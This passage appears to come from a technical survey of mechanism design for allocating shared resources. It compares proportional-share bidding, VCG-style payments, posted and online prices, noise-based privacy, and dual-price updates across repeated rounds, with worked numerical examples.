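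Caragiannis and colleagues simulated bidders who learn over many rounds with the Hedge algorithm, which gives more weight to bids that would have earned more in the past. With five agents, the most that any agent could gain by changing its bid fell toward zero. They then compared average total value for α between 0.1 and 1.

When all agents drew their valuations from the same distribution, α made almost no difference. For example, with ten agents and straight-line valuations, the average was 0.80 at α = 0.1 and 0.81 at α = 1. The proposed explanation is that an almost equal division is nearly optimal when valuations are similar. This is plausible for curved valuations but not for straight-line ones, where the best division gives everything to the agent with the highest value.

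When one agent valued the resource at 0.9 to 1 and the others at no more than 0.1, the average depended heavily on α. With ten agents and straight-line valuations, it was 0.92 at α = 0.1 but 0.50 at α = 1. The smallest α was not always best. With two agents, the average was 0.96 at α = 0.25 and 0.91 at α = 0.1.

These results support a low α, but they do not confirm the equilibrium theory. In the case with an average of 0.50, the best total is at least 0.9, so the Kelly equilibrium would produce at least 0.675. On average, the bidders must have been far from that equilibrium. They could also only bid in steps of 0.01, which is coarse for agents who value the whole resource at less than 0.1.

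### Full efficiency with unequal prices

A center that is willing to charge unequal prices can get an efficient equilibrium from one-number bids. It can keep the logarithmic valuations of the Kelly mechanism but charge the VCG payments that would follow if those valuations were true. If the other agents' bids add up to S, agent i then pays

S·ln(1 + θ_i/S).

For any set of bids, every agent pays the same marginal price for the resource, equal to the sum of all bids divided by the capacity. Each agent chooses a bid at which its marginal value equals this price, so all agents have the same marginal value in equilibrium, as efficiency requires. In the three-agent example, the equilibrium bids are 24, 16 and 8, the same as those of price-taking agents under the Kelly mechanism, but the payments are lower, at about 16.6, 13.0 and 7.3.

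Johari and Tsitsiklis show that this works for many families of substitute valuations. In the efficient equilibrium, each agent picks the number that gives its true marginal value at the amount it receives, though the resulting report may be wrong about the value of every other unit.

Rajiv Maheswaran and Tamer Başar had already proposed a mechanism of this type, called ESPA (*efficient signal proportional allocation*). It divides the resource in proportion to the bids and calculates payments with an integral. Caragiannis and colleagues consider the complexity of this rule a crucial drawback. But Yang and Hajek, who discovered the same family independently, point out that in one version an agent pays its own bid multiplied by the sum of the others' bids. In the three-agent example, this version gives payments of 12, 10.7 and 6.7.

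The other objection, that agents pay different prices per unit, applies to every version. With the simple rule, agent 1 pays 2 per unit and agent 3 pays 3.33. Yang and Hajek prove that in the efficient equilibrium, these unit prices never exceed the honest dual price. The center can bring the unit prices as close to the honest dual price as it likes by choosing a rule under which the cost of an extra unit barely rises with the bids.

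A more serious problem is that other equilibria may exist. Suppose agent 3 bids 120 under the logarithmic rule and the others bid 0. Agents 1 and 2 would have to pay 120/12 = 10 per unit for a first sliver, which is at least their marginal value, so they stay out. Agent 3 gets all 12 units and pays nothing because, according to their bids, the others lose nothing from its presence. Even if agent 3 can leave unwanted units idle, total value is only 18. Under the Kelly mechanism, agent 3 would have to pay its full bid of 120.

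With other valuations, such an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. Johari and Tsitsiklis rule it out by assuming that at least two agents have an infinite marginal value at zero, so they always want some of the resource. Maheswaran and Başar instead let the seller enter a small bid of its own.

In their comparison of mechanisms, Caragiannis and colleagues list every ESPA equilibrium as fully efficient, while the worst equilibrium of VCG with one-number bids has an efficiency of zero. But Johari and Tsitsiklis show that ESPA is a special case of VCG with one-number bids. The difference in efficiency comes from extra assumptions, and a center that cannot rely on them faces the risk of bluffing under both mechanisms.

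### Asking agents to propose the prices

Another approach is to have agents submit more than one number and use the KKT conditions to design the payments. In Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints*, each agent requests an amount and, for each resource it uses, proposes a price for the other agents to pay. Every Nash equilibrium is efficient if at least two agents compete for each resource and each agent gets a positive amount in the best division.

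*A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) describes a mechanism in which part of each agent's payment is proportional to its own proposed price times the unused capacity. If some capacity is idle, the agent can save money by proposing a lower price. If requests exceed capacity, this part is negative, and the agent gains by proposing a higher price. The other terms charge agents for what they request and give them a reason to agree on one price. When no agent wants to change its message, the KKT conditions hold and the division is efficient.

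In both papers, the agents' payments also add up to zero in equilibrium, and no agent does worse than by staying out. The mechanisms can combine both properties with efficiency because they require only a Nash equilibrium instead of truthful reporting.

The designs differ in what happens before equilibrium. Garjani and colleagues give every agent the amount it requests, so early requests may exceed the capacity. Sinha and Anastasopoulos scale requests down whenever they don't fit, which makes their version safer for a network link or a computing cluster with a hard limit. *Distributed Mechanism Design for Network Resource Allocation Problems* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) removes the need for a central party to collect all the messages, because each agent communicates only with its neighbors. Every equilibrium is still efficient.

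### How agents could reach the equilibrium

An agent's best bid depends on what the others bid under a Nash guarantee, but not under DSIC. In the Kelly mechanism, agent 1's best bid is 15.2 if the others bid 16 and 8, but 13.9 if they bid their equilibrium amounts. If the agents guess each other's bids wrong, the 3/4 bound no longer applies.

The standard definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that agents know one another's payoffs. Yang and Hajek think this assumption could be reasonable for power companies that let rivals inspect their plants, or for motorists who ration gasoline and can look into one another's tanks. They find it hard to justify in a communication network, where users constantly come and go.

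Their alternative is to let agents adjust their bids until the bids settle. If the three agents start with their price-taking bids in the Kelly mechanism and then repeatedly choose their best bids against the others' previous bids, the price falls from 4 to 2.71 and then to 2.62, already very close to equilibrium.

Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, prove that this kind of adjustment converges when true valuations are logarithmic. Such valuations can arise when mobile operators share bandwidth and each wants to balance speed and fairness among its own customers. Bids also converge if every agent instead moves its bid gradually in the direction that would have raised its last payoff, even with different step sizes.

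These proofs assume that all agents follow the same type of rule. In simulations that mixed two types of rule, bids sometimes did not reach equilibrium, although average payoffs stayed close to equilibrium levels. Agents who answered with their best bid each time converged fastest when everyone did the same, and earned the most on average in the mixed groups.

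## When a uniform dual price leaves little or nothing to gain

In some settings, an agent's report cannot change the dual price, or can change it so little that the agent gains almost nothing by lying. The center can then charge a uniform price per unit without VCG payments or specially designed bids.

### Posting a price before anyone reports

A price fixed in advance makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, but the center has to choose that price without the agents' reports. Suppose the center posts a price in the three-agent example and serves the agents in order of arrival until the 12 units run out. A price of 4 gives the efficient division. At a price of 3, the last agent to arrive gets 3 units less than it wants, and total value is 73 whatever the order. At a price of 5, the agents buy only 9 units, and total value is 62.5. Setting the price 1 too high therefore reduces total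 value by 13.5 in this example, compared with 3 for setting it 1 too low.

Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014) prove in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* that a center can achieve at least half of the best expected total value by posting item prices, if it knows how likely each valuation is. The result covers bundles of different items and all valuations with diminishing returns, whatever order the buyers arrive in.

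When the center sells a single item to buyers with independent values, it can charge M/2, where M is the expected highest value. The item sells with some probability q, so expected revenue is qM/2. Each buyer finds the item still available with probability at least 1 − q, so the buyers' expected payoffs add up to at least (1 − q)M/2. Expected revenue and payoffs therefore total at least M/2.

Without a forecast, the center can set the price from what earlier arrivals bought. *Mechanism Design for Online Resource Allocation* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studies requests that arrive one at a time, each for a fixed amount. The center posts a price, the agent buys or leaves, and the price rises as the resource fills up. The price is always the center's prediction of the dual price that would be right once everyone has arrived.

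The center needs to know only the lowest and highest possible values per unit, L and H. If supplying the resource costs nothing, the best price after selling a share y of the capacity is

L for y < ω,  and  L·e^(y/ω − 1) for y ≥ ω,  where ω = 1/(1 + ln(H/L)).

With 12 units and values between 2 and 10 per unit, ω is about 0.38. The center sells the first 4.6 units at a price of 2. The price then rises, reaching 5 after 8.8 units and 10 when all 12 are sold. The accepted requests are always worth at least 38% of the best total the center could have achieved if it had known all the arrivals in advance.

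In a bad case, every agent so far has valued its request at exactly the posted price, and the price has reached 5. The accepted requests are worth 23 in total. Many agents then arrive with values just under 5 per unit. The center rejects them all, although their requests would have filled the 12 units and been worth almost 60 in total.

Weak duality rules out a worse outcome. If the price ends at λ, the best total in hindsight is at most 12λ plus what the accepted agents gained over the prices they paid. The payments alone come to 12λω once the price has started to rise, so the accepted requests are worth at least a share ω of the best total.

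This loss can occur even if every agent is honest, because no method that must decide on each request without knowing the later ones can guarantee a larger share. The guarantee weakens slowly as values become more varied, and is still about 18% when H is 100 times L.

Tan and colleagues assume that each request is tiny compared with the capacity. An agent has no reason to lie about its value, because the center never asks for it, and no reason to wait, because the price never falls. But an agent that returns for more pays a price that its own earlier purchases helped to raise. Tan and colleagues also derive the best price curves for a center whose costs rise with use, as a data center's electricity bill does. *Online Combinatorial Auctions for Resource Allocation with Supply Costs and Capacity Limits* (2022) does the same for bundles of several resources.

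### Pricing each agent from the others' reports

When all agents report at the same time, the center could give each one a price that depends only on the others' reports. One choice is the dual price that would clear the market without that agent. In the three-agent example, these prices are 1, 2 and 3 for agents 1, 2 and 3. Agent 1 then wants 9 units, agent 2 wants 6 and agent 3 wants 3. Truthful reporting is optimal for each agent, but the requests total 18 units and only 12 are available.

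The price without agent 1 is the starting point of agent 1's residual price curve. It is right for the first small amount of computing time agent 1 takes, but too low for the rest, so charging each agent a flat price at this starting level encourages them all to take too much. VCG payments avoid this by charging for each additional amount at the corresponding price on the agent's curve.

With n agents of the example's form, the excess demand is C/(n − 1), or about one agent's average share. The center can remove it by calculating each agent's price as if capacity were smaller by C/n. In the example, calculating with 8 units instead of 12 gives prices of 3, 4 and 5. The agents then want 7, 4 and 1 units, which add up to 12. Total value is 75 out of a possible 76, and truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy.

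The trick works only if the center knows that every agent's marginal value falls by 1 per unit and every agent receives some of the resource. If an agent requests nothing at its price, the others' requests exceed capacity again. The center also gives up the single price, and the largest user pays 3 per unit while the smallest pays 5. These differences shrink as more agents join, because leaving out one agent hardly changes the price.

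### Agents that want one unit each

If every agent wants at most one unit, the center can charge a single dual price and still make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, as long as it picks the right one. Suppose two units are for sale and three agents value a unit at 10, 8 and 5. At any price between 5 and 8, two agents buy. Each of these prices is an optimal dual price, because it gives a dual function value of 18, the value of the best allocation.

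If the center charges the lowest of these prices, 5, the winners pay an amount set by the third agent, which gets nothing. A winner's report affects only whether it wins, so no one gains by lying. The price is also the VCG payment, since each winner deprives the third agent of a unit worth 5.

If the center charges the highest clearing price, 8, agent 2's own report sets that price. Agent 2 pays 8 for a unit worth 8 and gains nothing. If it reported 6 instead, it would still win, the highest clearing price would fall to 6, and it would gain 2.

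The ordinary price update stops at the first price where demand fits within capacity, so the result depends on the starting price. It stops at about 5 when it starts from zero and at about 8 when it starts from 10. A high starting price keeps requests within capacity, but here it gives the winners a reason to understate their values.

The result extends to items that differ from one another. Suppose three teams each want one of two time slots on a machine.

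| | Morning slot | Evening slot |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 | 6 |
| Team B | 8 | 7 |
| Team C | 5 | 4 |

The best allocation gives A the morning and B the evening. Many pairs of prices support it, from 5 and 4 up to 10 and 7. *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* (Leonard, 1983) showed that in problems of this kind the smallest clearing prices equal the VCG payments. For example, without A, C could use the morning slot, which is worth 5 to it, so A's VCG payment is 5, the same as the slot's lowest clearing price. Charging the smallest prices therefore makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

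*Multi-Item Auctions* (Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, 1986) describes an auction that finds these prices. Every price starts at zero. Whenever more bidders want the items in a set than there are items in it, the auction raises the prices in the smallest such set. In the example, all three teams first want the morning, so its price rises to 1. B and C are then indifferent between the slots. Three teams now compete for two slots, so both prices rise together until they reach 5 and 4, where C is willing to drop out.

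Leonard argued his result informally, and *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) gives a full proof for landing slots at a busy airport. There are more slots than flights, so some slots are free. At the smallest prices, a chain of indifferent flights connects every slot to a free one. If a group of slots were not connected this way, the market could lower all their prices together without changing any flight's choice, so the prices would not be the smallest. The chain shows how the other flights would move if one flight were removed, and the value of that rearrangement is the removed flight's VCG payment.

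*Note on VCG vs. Price Raising for Matching Markets* (2016) stresses that this equivalence holds only for the clearing prices that are best for the buyers. A center that computes an arbitrary optimal dual solution may not get these prices. In the airport application, the proof also treats each flight as a separate agent, so the result does not cover an airline that wants slots for several flights in the same period.

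It fails because an agent that wants several units can lower the price of one by giving up another. In the earlier two-unit auction, B's losing bid of 6 is the smallest clearing price, so A pays 12 for two units. A's VCG payment is 6, because B loses just one unit.

Splitting such an agent into several bidders who want one unit each doesn't help. *A flow-based ascending auction to compute buyer-optimal Walrasian prices* (Eickhoff, McCormick and colleagues, 2023) describes a lone buyer who wants two different items, worth 5 and 1 to it. With no competition, the smallest clearing prices are zero. If the auction treats the buyer as two bidders, both prefer the first item until its price reaches 4, so the buyer pays 4 because it competes with itself. The paper's auction finds the smallest clearing prices for agents that want many units, but these prices no longer equal the VCG payments.

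Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) point out that most theory about selling many units had assumed that no bidder buys more than one, and that almost all policy advice rested on this assumption. They say such advice led to the US Treasury's experiment with uniform-price auctions. When they allowed each bidder to buy two units, the conclusions changed dramatically.

### Many small agents

Agents that want several units can still find lying nearly worthless if there are enough of them. Suppose n agents have valuations of the form a_i·x − x²/2, all receive something, and all but one are truthful. When the price rises by 1, the other agents ask for n − 1 fewer units in total, so the remaining agent's residual price curve has slope s = 1/(n − 1). Its own marginal value falls at rate c = 1. If it would truthfully receive x*, the earlier formula gives

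gain = (s·x*)² / (2(c + 2s)) = x*² / (2(n² − 1)).

The agent can take a fraction 1/(n + 1) less than its truthful amount and raise its payoff by a fraction 1/(n² − 1) over the truthful payoff of x*²/2.

| Number of agents | Best reduction in the amount | Gain in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

As the number of agents grows, the gain from misreporting falls much faster than the reduction in what the agent takes. An agent among 100 would still do best by taking 1% less, but it would gain less than 0.002 on a truthful payoff of 18. If the center accepts only reports of the form a_i·x − x²/2 and everyone still receives something, this bound also holds whatever the others report, so truthful reporting is approximately dominant.

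The losses are also small when every agent shades its report. Suppose there are 100 copies of each of the three agents, with 1,200 units to share, and each agent can misstate only its number a_i. The equilibrium price is then 3.99 instead of 4, and total value falls by about 0.004 out of 7,600.

John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general version of this for exchange economies in 1976. They considered a sequence of growing economies in which each trader becomes negligible and the mix of traders approaches a limit. If the clearing prices vary continuously near this limit, the most any trader can gain by misreporting its demand tends to zero.

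Without the condition on prices, an agent can gain by misreporting even in a large market. Suppose 1,000 units are for sale, 1,000 agents value one unit at 10, and another 1,000 value one unit at 5. Every price from 5 to 10 clears the market. If the center charges the highest market-clearing price, a winner who reports truthfully pays 10 and gains nothing. By reporting 6 instead, it lowers the price to 6 for everyone and gains 4. The gain would be just as large with a million units and a million agents of each kind, because a single report could still lower the price from 10 to 6.

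Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish avoid such cases with strategy-proofness in the large, the looser standard under which the other participants report at random. They assume that these reports are drawn independently from one distribution and that the set of possible reports is finite.

Random reports fill the gap between 5 and 10. If 2,000 agents' values are spread from 0 to 10, neighboring values are about 0.005 apart, so the lowest winner can lower the price by only about that much. Uniform-price auctions meet the criterion, but auctions in which winners pay their own bids do not, because a bidder that expects to win comfortably can always gain by bidding less, however many rivals it has.

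The criterion averages over likely reports, so it suits a center whose users are varied and unpredictable. It is of little use for judging a particular day when demand has a large gap at the margin.

### Where size does not help

The number of agents is a poor guide if one of them is large. Let f be an agent's share of the market's response to the price, meaning the fall in its own honest demand when the price rises by 1, divided by the fall in everyone's. With straight-line demand, the agent can raise its payoff by a share of

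f² / (1 − f²).

For n equal agents of the example's form, f is 1/n and this reduces to the formula above. But an agent with f = 1/3 can gain 12.5% whether it faces two rivals or 2,000, and one with f = 1/2 can gain 33%. A center deciding whether to rely on dual pricing should therefore estimate f for its largest users instead of counting participants.

The share also has to be measured separately for each scarce resource. If only three of a network's 10,000 data flows cross a congested link, each accounts for about a third of the response to that link's price. Pooling interchangeable machines from several sites into one market, as Google does with its chips, reduces this problem, but it doesn't help users who need something available at only one site.

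Coalitions raise f in the same way. If 10 of 100 equal agents choose their requests together, their combined share is 0.1 and each gains about 1%, a hundred times what it could gain alone. The other 90 each gain about 2%, because they get the lower price without buying less than they want. A member that quit while the other nine carried on would gain about 1.6% instead of 1%. This makes a coalition of independent members hard to hold together, though a single company taking part under ten names would not have this problem.

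Even a market of equal, independent agents can settle at a low price if the agents' reports barely respond to it. Suppose 100 agents each have the valuation 8x − x²/2 and share 400 units. If all are honest, the price is 4 and each gets 4 units. Now suppose each submits the demand curve

4 − 0.0135(λ − 1).

The market clears at a price of 1. As with the three agents' steep curves earlier, this is an equilibrium, because the full cost of obtaining slightly more is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 per unit, which equals each agent's marginal value. Even with 100 bidders, the center collects only a quarter of the revenue it would collect under honest reporting. The large-market results don't exclude this outcome, because they assume that the other agents report honestly or at random.

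### Hiding each agent's influence with noise

A center can limit each agent's influence on the price by adding random noise to it. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2014) do this with dual decomposition in *Jointly Private Convex Programming*. In one of their examples, an electricity company schedules when apartments' air conditioners may run. The noise addresses two problems: customers may not want neighbors to find out when they are home, and they may lie about it to get cheaper cooling.

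In each round, the center adds up every agent's best response to the current price, adds noise to the excess demand, and then updates the price. The final price is the average over all rounds. The noise is large enough to make the sequence of prices *differentially private*, which means that if one agent changes its report, the probability of any set of price sequences rises by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny amount δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

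The allocation as a whole can't be private in this sense, because what an agent receives has to depend on what it wants. Hsu and colleagues therefore use *joint* differential privacy, which requires only that an agent's report has little effect on what all the other agents receive. The allocation meets this requirement if the center posts the noisy prices publicly and computes each agent's amount from these prices and that agent's own report.

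The link to truthfulness has two parts. For any given sequence of prices, a truthful agent gets an amount within some tolerance α of its best choice at the final price. The center ensures this by replacing the amount of any agent that would do worse. A lie could therefore help noticeably only by changing the prices, and privacy limits how much it can change them. In expectation,

payoff from lying ≤ e^ε · (payoff from truth) + γ.

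The extra term γ is slightly more than α when ε and δ are small. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so an agent with a truthful payoff of 8 can gain at most about 0.84 plus γ.

This holds whatever the other agents report, so truthful reporting is approximately dominant, even against the nearly flat demand curves above. But the result covers only lies about agents' valuations and about which allocations they can use. The center must be able to check how much of each resource an agent's allocation uses. A truthful agent may also take a small loss of at most α.

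Accuracy suffers because the center no longer charges exactly the right price. Total demand may exceed the capacity, and total value may fall short of the best. Hsu and colleagues bound both errors by multiples of

R ≈ k·τ·σ/ε,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here k is the number of shared resources, τ is a bound on the prices, and σ measures how much one agent can change the excess demand. Halving ε doubles the errors. A smaller α increases them too, because the center then has to replace more agents' amounts. Running more rounds requires more noise in each one, since every new price reveals a little more about the agents.

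R hardly depends on the number of agents, so the errors matter less in a larger market. Suppose there is one resource, all values, prices and requests are at most 1, and ε and α are both 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, demand may exceed capacity by about 120 units, which is 12% of a capacity of 1,000 but 0.12% of a capacity of 100,000.

The omitted factors are large, however. For problems with linear valuations, Hsu and colleagues also give a version that holds back enough capacity in advance to make sure the requests fit. For a million agents that want at most one unit each, with δ at one in a million and a permitted 5% chance of failure, their formula gives a reserve of about 300 million units. The guarantee is therefore no use for a market of that size. Less noise might be enough in practice, but a designer would have to show this by testing.

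Noise is also unnecessary in the smooth quadratic example, where having 100 agents is enough to keep the gain from lying at 0.01%. Noise is most useful when one report could make the price jump, or when the center can't assume anything about how the others report.

### Noise without a center or payments

The method above still needs a center to add up the requests and announce prices. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) gives a method that needs no center. Each agent exchanges noisy messages only with its neighbors, and the agents together estimate the average of everyone's decisions. The method uses neither dual prices nor payments to a center. It applies to problems where each agent's cost depends on its own decision and on this average.

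Their example is overnight charging of electric cars, where the electricity price in each hour rises with total use. A car owner who wants to charge after midnight can understate how much electricity their household will use before midnight and overstate how much it will use afterwards. The algorithm then moves the other cars' charging to the earlier hours, which makes electricity after midnight cheaper for that owner.

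Chen and colleagues prove that no agent can reduce its expected cost by more than

η = K + 2εD,

however many rounds the algorithm runs. D is the largest cost an agent can have, and ε is again the privacy level. Earlier methods lose their guarantee as the number of rounds grows without limit.

This guarantee is weak because of the constant K, which bounds how much an agent's cost can change when its own decision changes. If an agent's cost were its own decision, a number between 0 and 1, K would be at least 1, which is the most the agent could gain. More noise shrinks only the second term, which accounts for what the agent gains by influencing the others.

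The guarantee also reduces accuracy. To keep ε finite over endless rounds, the agents must shrink their steps so quickly that they may stop moving before they reach the best solution. The remaining error has a constant part and a part proportional to 1/η², so a stricter limit on lying increases the error. Chen and colleagues prove convergence to the exact solution only for steps that shrink more slowly, and the bound on lying doesn't cover those steps.

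Chen and colleagues simulated 100,000 cars of ten models charging between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The noisy algorithm reduced both what untruthful owners saved and how much their lies raised the total cost. But with the settings that guarantee the bound on lying, it produced a less accurate schedule. Chen and colleagues concede that without payments, owners may have less reason to take part and may charge when they like.

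## How to update dual prices over many rounds with the same agents

An agent that appears only once has no reason to lie about its value when it faces a posted price. Teams that share a machine come back every day, and their reports today can affect the price they face tomorrow.

*Incentive-Aware Dynamic Resource Allocation under Long-Term Cost Constraints* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a center that faces the same K agents for T rounds. In each round, the center gives one indivisible resource, such as an hour on a machine, to one agent or to no one. Agent i's value for the hour, v_i, changes from round to round, and only agent i knows it. Serving agent i also uses an amount c_i of something the center must ration over the T rounds, such as electricity. The center observes c_i and must keep average use per round within a budget ρ. The dual price λ is therefore a price for electricity,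 not machine time.

### Adjusting the price after every round

*Online primal-dual allocation* keeps to the budget without a forecast of demand. Each agent reports a value u_i, and the center gives the hour to the agent with the highest *adjusted report*, u_i − λc_i. If every adjusted report is negative, no one gets the hour. The center then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(electricity used − ρ)).

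This is the update from dual decomposition with step size η, except that the center allocates at every step instead of waiting for the price to settle. If an allocation would exceed the total budget, the center withholds it.

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyze a general version of this method for truthful requests, such as those a hotel or an online advertiser handles. Heavy use raises the price, which steers the next allocations toward agents that use less, so the center never runs out much too early. They measure performance by *regret*, the best total value the center could have reached if it had known every request in advance, minus the total it actually reaches. If the requests are independent draws from one distribution, expected regret is at most

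C₁ + C₂ηT + C₃/η,

where the three constants don't depend on T. The middle term is large if the step is so big that the price keeps jumping around, and the last is large if the step is so small that the price takes a long time to reach the right level. A step proportional to 1/√T balances the two, and regret then grows in proportion to √T.

With one budget of ρ = 0.5, and values and consumption of at most 1, their constants give a bound of 2 + 3√T. That is 302 over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.03 per round, and about 0.003 per round over a million rounds. No method can guarantee slower growth than √T for every distribution, even if it knows the distribution. If an adversary picks the requests, the method guarantees only a fixed fraction of the best total.

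### How a report today changes the price tomorrow

If the hour is free, every agent has a reason to exaggerate. Dai and colleagues therefore charge the winner

λc_i + the highest adjusted report among the other agents,

counting that report as zero if it is negative. For a given λ, this works like a second-price auction, so an agent does best within the round by reporting truthfully. The charge is the VCG payment for a single round in which electricity costs λ per unit.

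But Dai and colleagues point out that a misreport can change who gets the hour today and can also change tomorrow's price, because λ responds to how much electricity today's winner uses. The payment removes only the gain from changing today's allocation.

A two-round example shows the difference. Agent A's job uses 3 units of electricity and agent B's uses 1. The budget is 4 units across both rounds, so ρ = 2. The price starts at 2 and the step size is 1. A values the hour at 10 in round 1 and at 9 in round 2. B values it at 5 in both rounds and always reports truthfully.

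| | Price | A's adjusted report | B's adjusted report | Winner's payment | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful, round 1 | 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 | A pays 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 |
| A truthful, round 2 | 3 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 | B pays 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 |
| A reports 8 in round 1 | 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | B pays 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 |
| A then truthful, round 2 | 1 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 | A pays 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 |

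Within each round, A cannot do better than tell the truth. In round 1 no report earns it more than 1, and in round 2, at a price of 3, winning would cost it 11. Across both rounds, though, A doubles its payoff by letting B win round 1, because the price then falls to 1 instead of rising to 3. Total value drops from 15 to 14, and B's payoff from 2 to 1. In terms of the taxation principle, A's first report changes its menu for round 2, though it cannot change its menu for round 1.

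An agent can also use the price against a rival. Dai and colleagues describe two agents that draw on separate budgets. If one understates its value for a while, the other wins every round, and the price on the winner's budget climbs. The agent that understated its value then wins more often.

A VCG payment that covered both rounds at once would remove A's incentive to lie. Without A, B would get the hour in both rounds, for a total value of 10. If A were truthful, B would get it once, so A would pay 5 and have a payoff of 5. If A lied to win the second round instead, it would still pay 5, but the hour would be worth only 9, so its payoff would be 4. But the center would have to know the values for round 2 before it allocated round 1.

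The *dynamic pivot mechanism* of Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki uses expectations in place of this knowledge. As Novikov describes it, each agent pays in every period for the harm its presence does to the others, so its net payoff equals what it adds to total value, and it never has a reason to leave. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) presents it as one of a family of dynamic Groves mechanisms. To compute the payments, the center needs a model of how values change over time. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) shows how a seller can learn the mechanism during a long series of auctions. Dai and colleagues instead keep the simple one-round payment and limit what an agent can gain through the price.

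### Freezing the price and testing reports at random

The *Incentive-Aware Primal-Dual* framework divides the T rounds into blocks, called epochs, and changes the price only between epochs. A lie can still affect the next epoch's price, but the agent has to wait for the benefit. The delay makes lying less attractive because the framework assumes that agents are impatient. An agent values a payoff one round away at only γ times the same payoff now, for some γ below 1. In the two-round example, lying gives A 2γ instead of 1, so A benefits from lying only if γ is above one half.

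Even with a delay, an agent loses nothing from a lie that changes nothing today. The center therefore tests reports in some rounds, called *exploration rounds*. After the agents report in each round, it decides at random whether to make that round an exploration round, with a probability that gives one per epoch on average. In an exploration round, it picks one agent at random and draws a random price between 0 and 1, the range of possible values. The agent gets the hour at that price if its report is at least as high. Otherwise, no one gets the hour.

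Suppose an agent values the hour at 0.8 and reports 0.6. If the random price falls between the two, which happens with probability 0.2, the agent misses a purchase that would have earned it 0.1 on average. The expected loss is 0.02, or half the square of the misreport. Overstating has the same cost, because the agent may have to pay more than the hour is worth. Since each agent faces a test in only a fraction 1/(K·n) of rounds, where n is the length of the epoch, Dai and colleagues compare

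expected loss ≥ (u − v)² / (2Kn)  with  gain ≤ γ^m / (1 − γ),

where m is the number of rounds left in the epoch. The loss is small but immediate, while the gain shrinks exponentially with the wait. A large misreport can therefore pay only near the end of an epoch.

With five agents, γ = 0.9 and epochs of 1,000 rounds, these bounds imply that an agent can gain from a misreport of 0.5 only in about the last 122 rounds, and from one of 0.001 only in about the last 240. The number of rounds in which misreporting might help grows with the logarithm of the epoch's length, so they make up a small share of a very long epoch. With epochs of 100 rounds, however, the bounds do not rule out a gain from a misreport of 0.5 in any round.

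### What freezing costs and how prediction recovers it

The simple version of the mechanism sets the price for each new epoch in proportion to how far past use has exceeded the budget, with a maximum price of 1/ρ. This method, *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, is standard in online learning, but here it can correct the price only between epochs.

That creates a conflict between incentives and learning. In each epoch, the center loses about one round to exploration and a few to misreporting near the end, so L epochs add a loss of order L. Fewer epochs reduce this loss but leave bad prices in place for longer. In the worst case, any method that changes its decision only L times has regret of order T/√L. The two losses balance at L = T^(2/3), so total regret is of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 10,000 epochs of 100 rounds and regret of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 for truthful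 agents, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dai and colleagues call this the "price of incentives".

Their refined version avoids most of it by using past reports, which the mechanism has made mostly truthful. At the start of an epoch, the center can replay the earlier rounds at any candidate price, work out who would have won, and estimate how much electricity the next epoch would use. If a price causes each round to use 0.1 units too much, an epoch of 100 rounds will exceed the target by 10 units, and the excess grows in proportion to the epoch's length. A good forecast lets the center correct for this in advance, leaving chance variation, which grows only with the square root of the length.

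The center needs the forecast to choose the price, but the forecast depends on the price. So the center looks for a *fixed point*, a price that the update rule returns when given the forecast for that same price. An exact fixed point may not exist, because a tiny price change can switch the winner of a past round and make the forecast jump. Dai and colleagues prove that an approximate one is enough.

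The table gives their guarantees for K agents and d separate budgets, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| | Simple version | Predictive version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of epochs | T^(2/3) | √T |
| Regret | (K² + √d)·T^(2/3) | (K² + d)·√T |
| Rounds with a sizable misreport | K·T^(2/3) | K·√T |

A misreport counts as "sizable" if it is at least T^(−1/3) in the simple version, or at least 1/√t in round t of the predictive version. Both thresholds are small for most of a long game, so reports are very close to the truth in most rounds. Both versions always meet the budgets, because the center refuses any allocation that would exceed one. The √T growth matches what is possible with truthful agents.

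The framework also handles several identical units per round. The center then charges full VCG payments in each round, since a uniform price would bring back demand reduction.

### Simulations with learning agents

Dai and colleagues tested the mechanism on agents that learn to lie through *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run payoff of each possible report. Five agents with γ = 0.9 played the same 1,000-round game 1,000 times. The table shows the total value they ended up producing, as a percentage of the best total in hindsight. The first column gives the result for the better of two standard primal-dual methods, one of which is from Balseiro and colleagues.

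| Setting | Standard method, no payments | Simple version | Predictive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job uses all five budgets | 67.8% | 85.0% | 87.4% |
| Agents available at random | 59.0% | 85.5% | 89.5% |
| One agent on one budget, four on another | 82.0% | 89.3% | 85.6% |
| Higher-value jobs tend to use more | 53.0% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| Up to three units per round | 69.8% | 88.9% | not tested |

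The improvement is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of frozen prices. The standard methods charge nothing, so their agents can gain by exaggerating even within a single round. In the first setting, the rank correlation between an agent's values and its reports was at most 0.06 without payments and 0.75 under the simple version.

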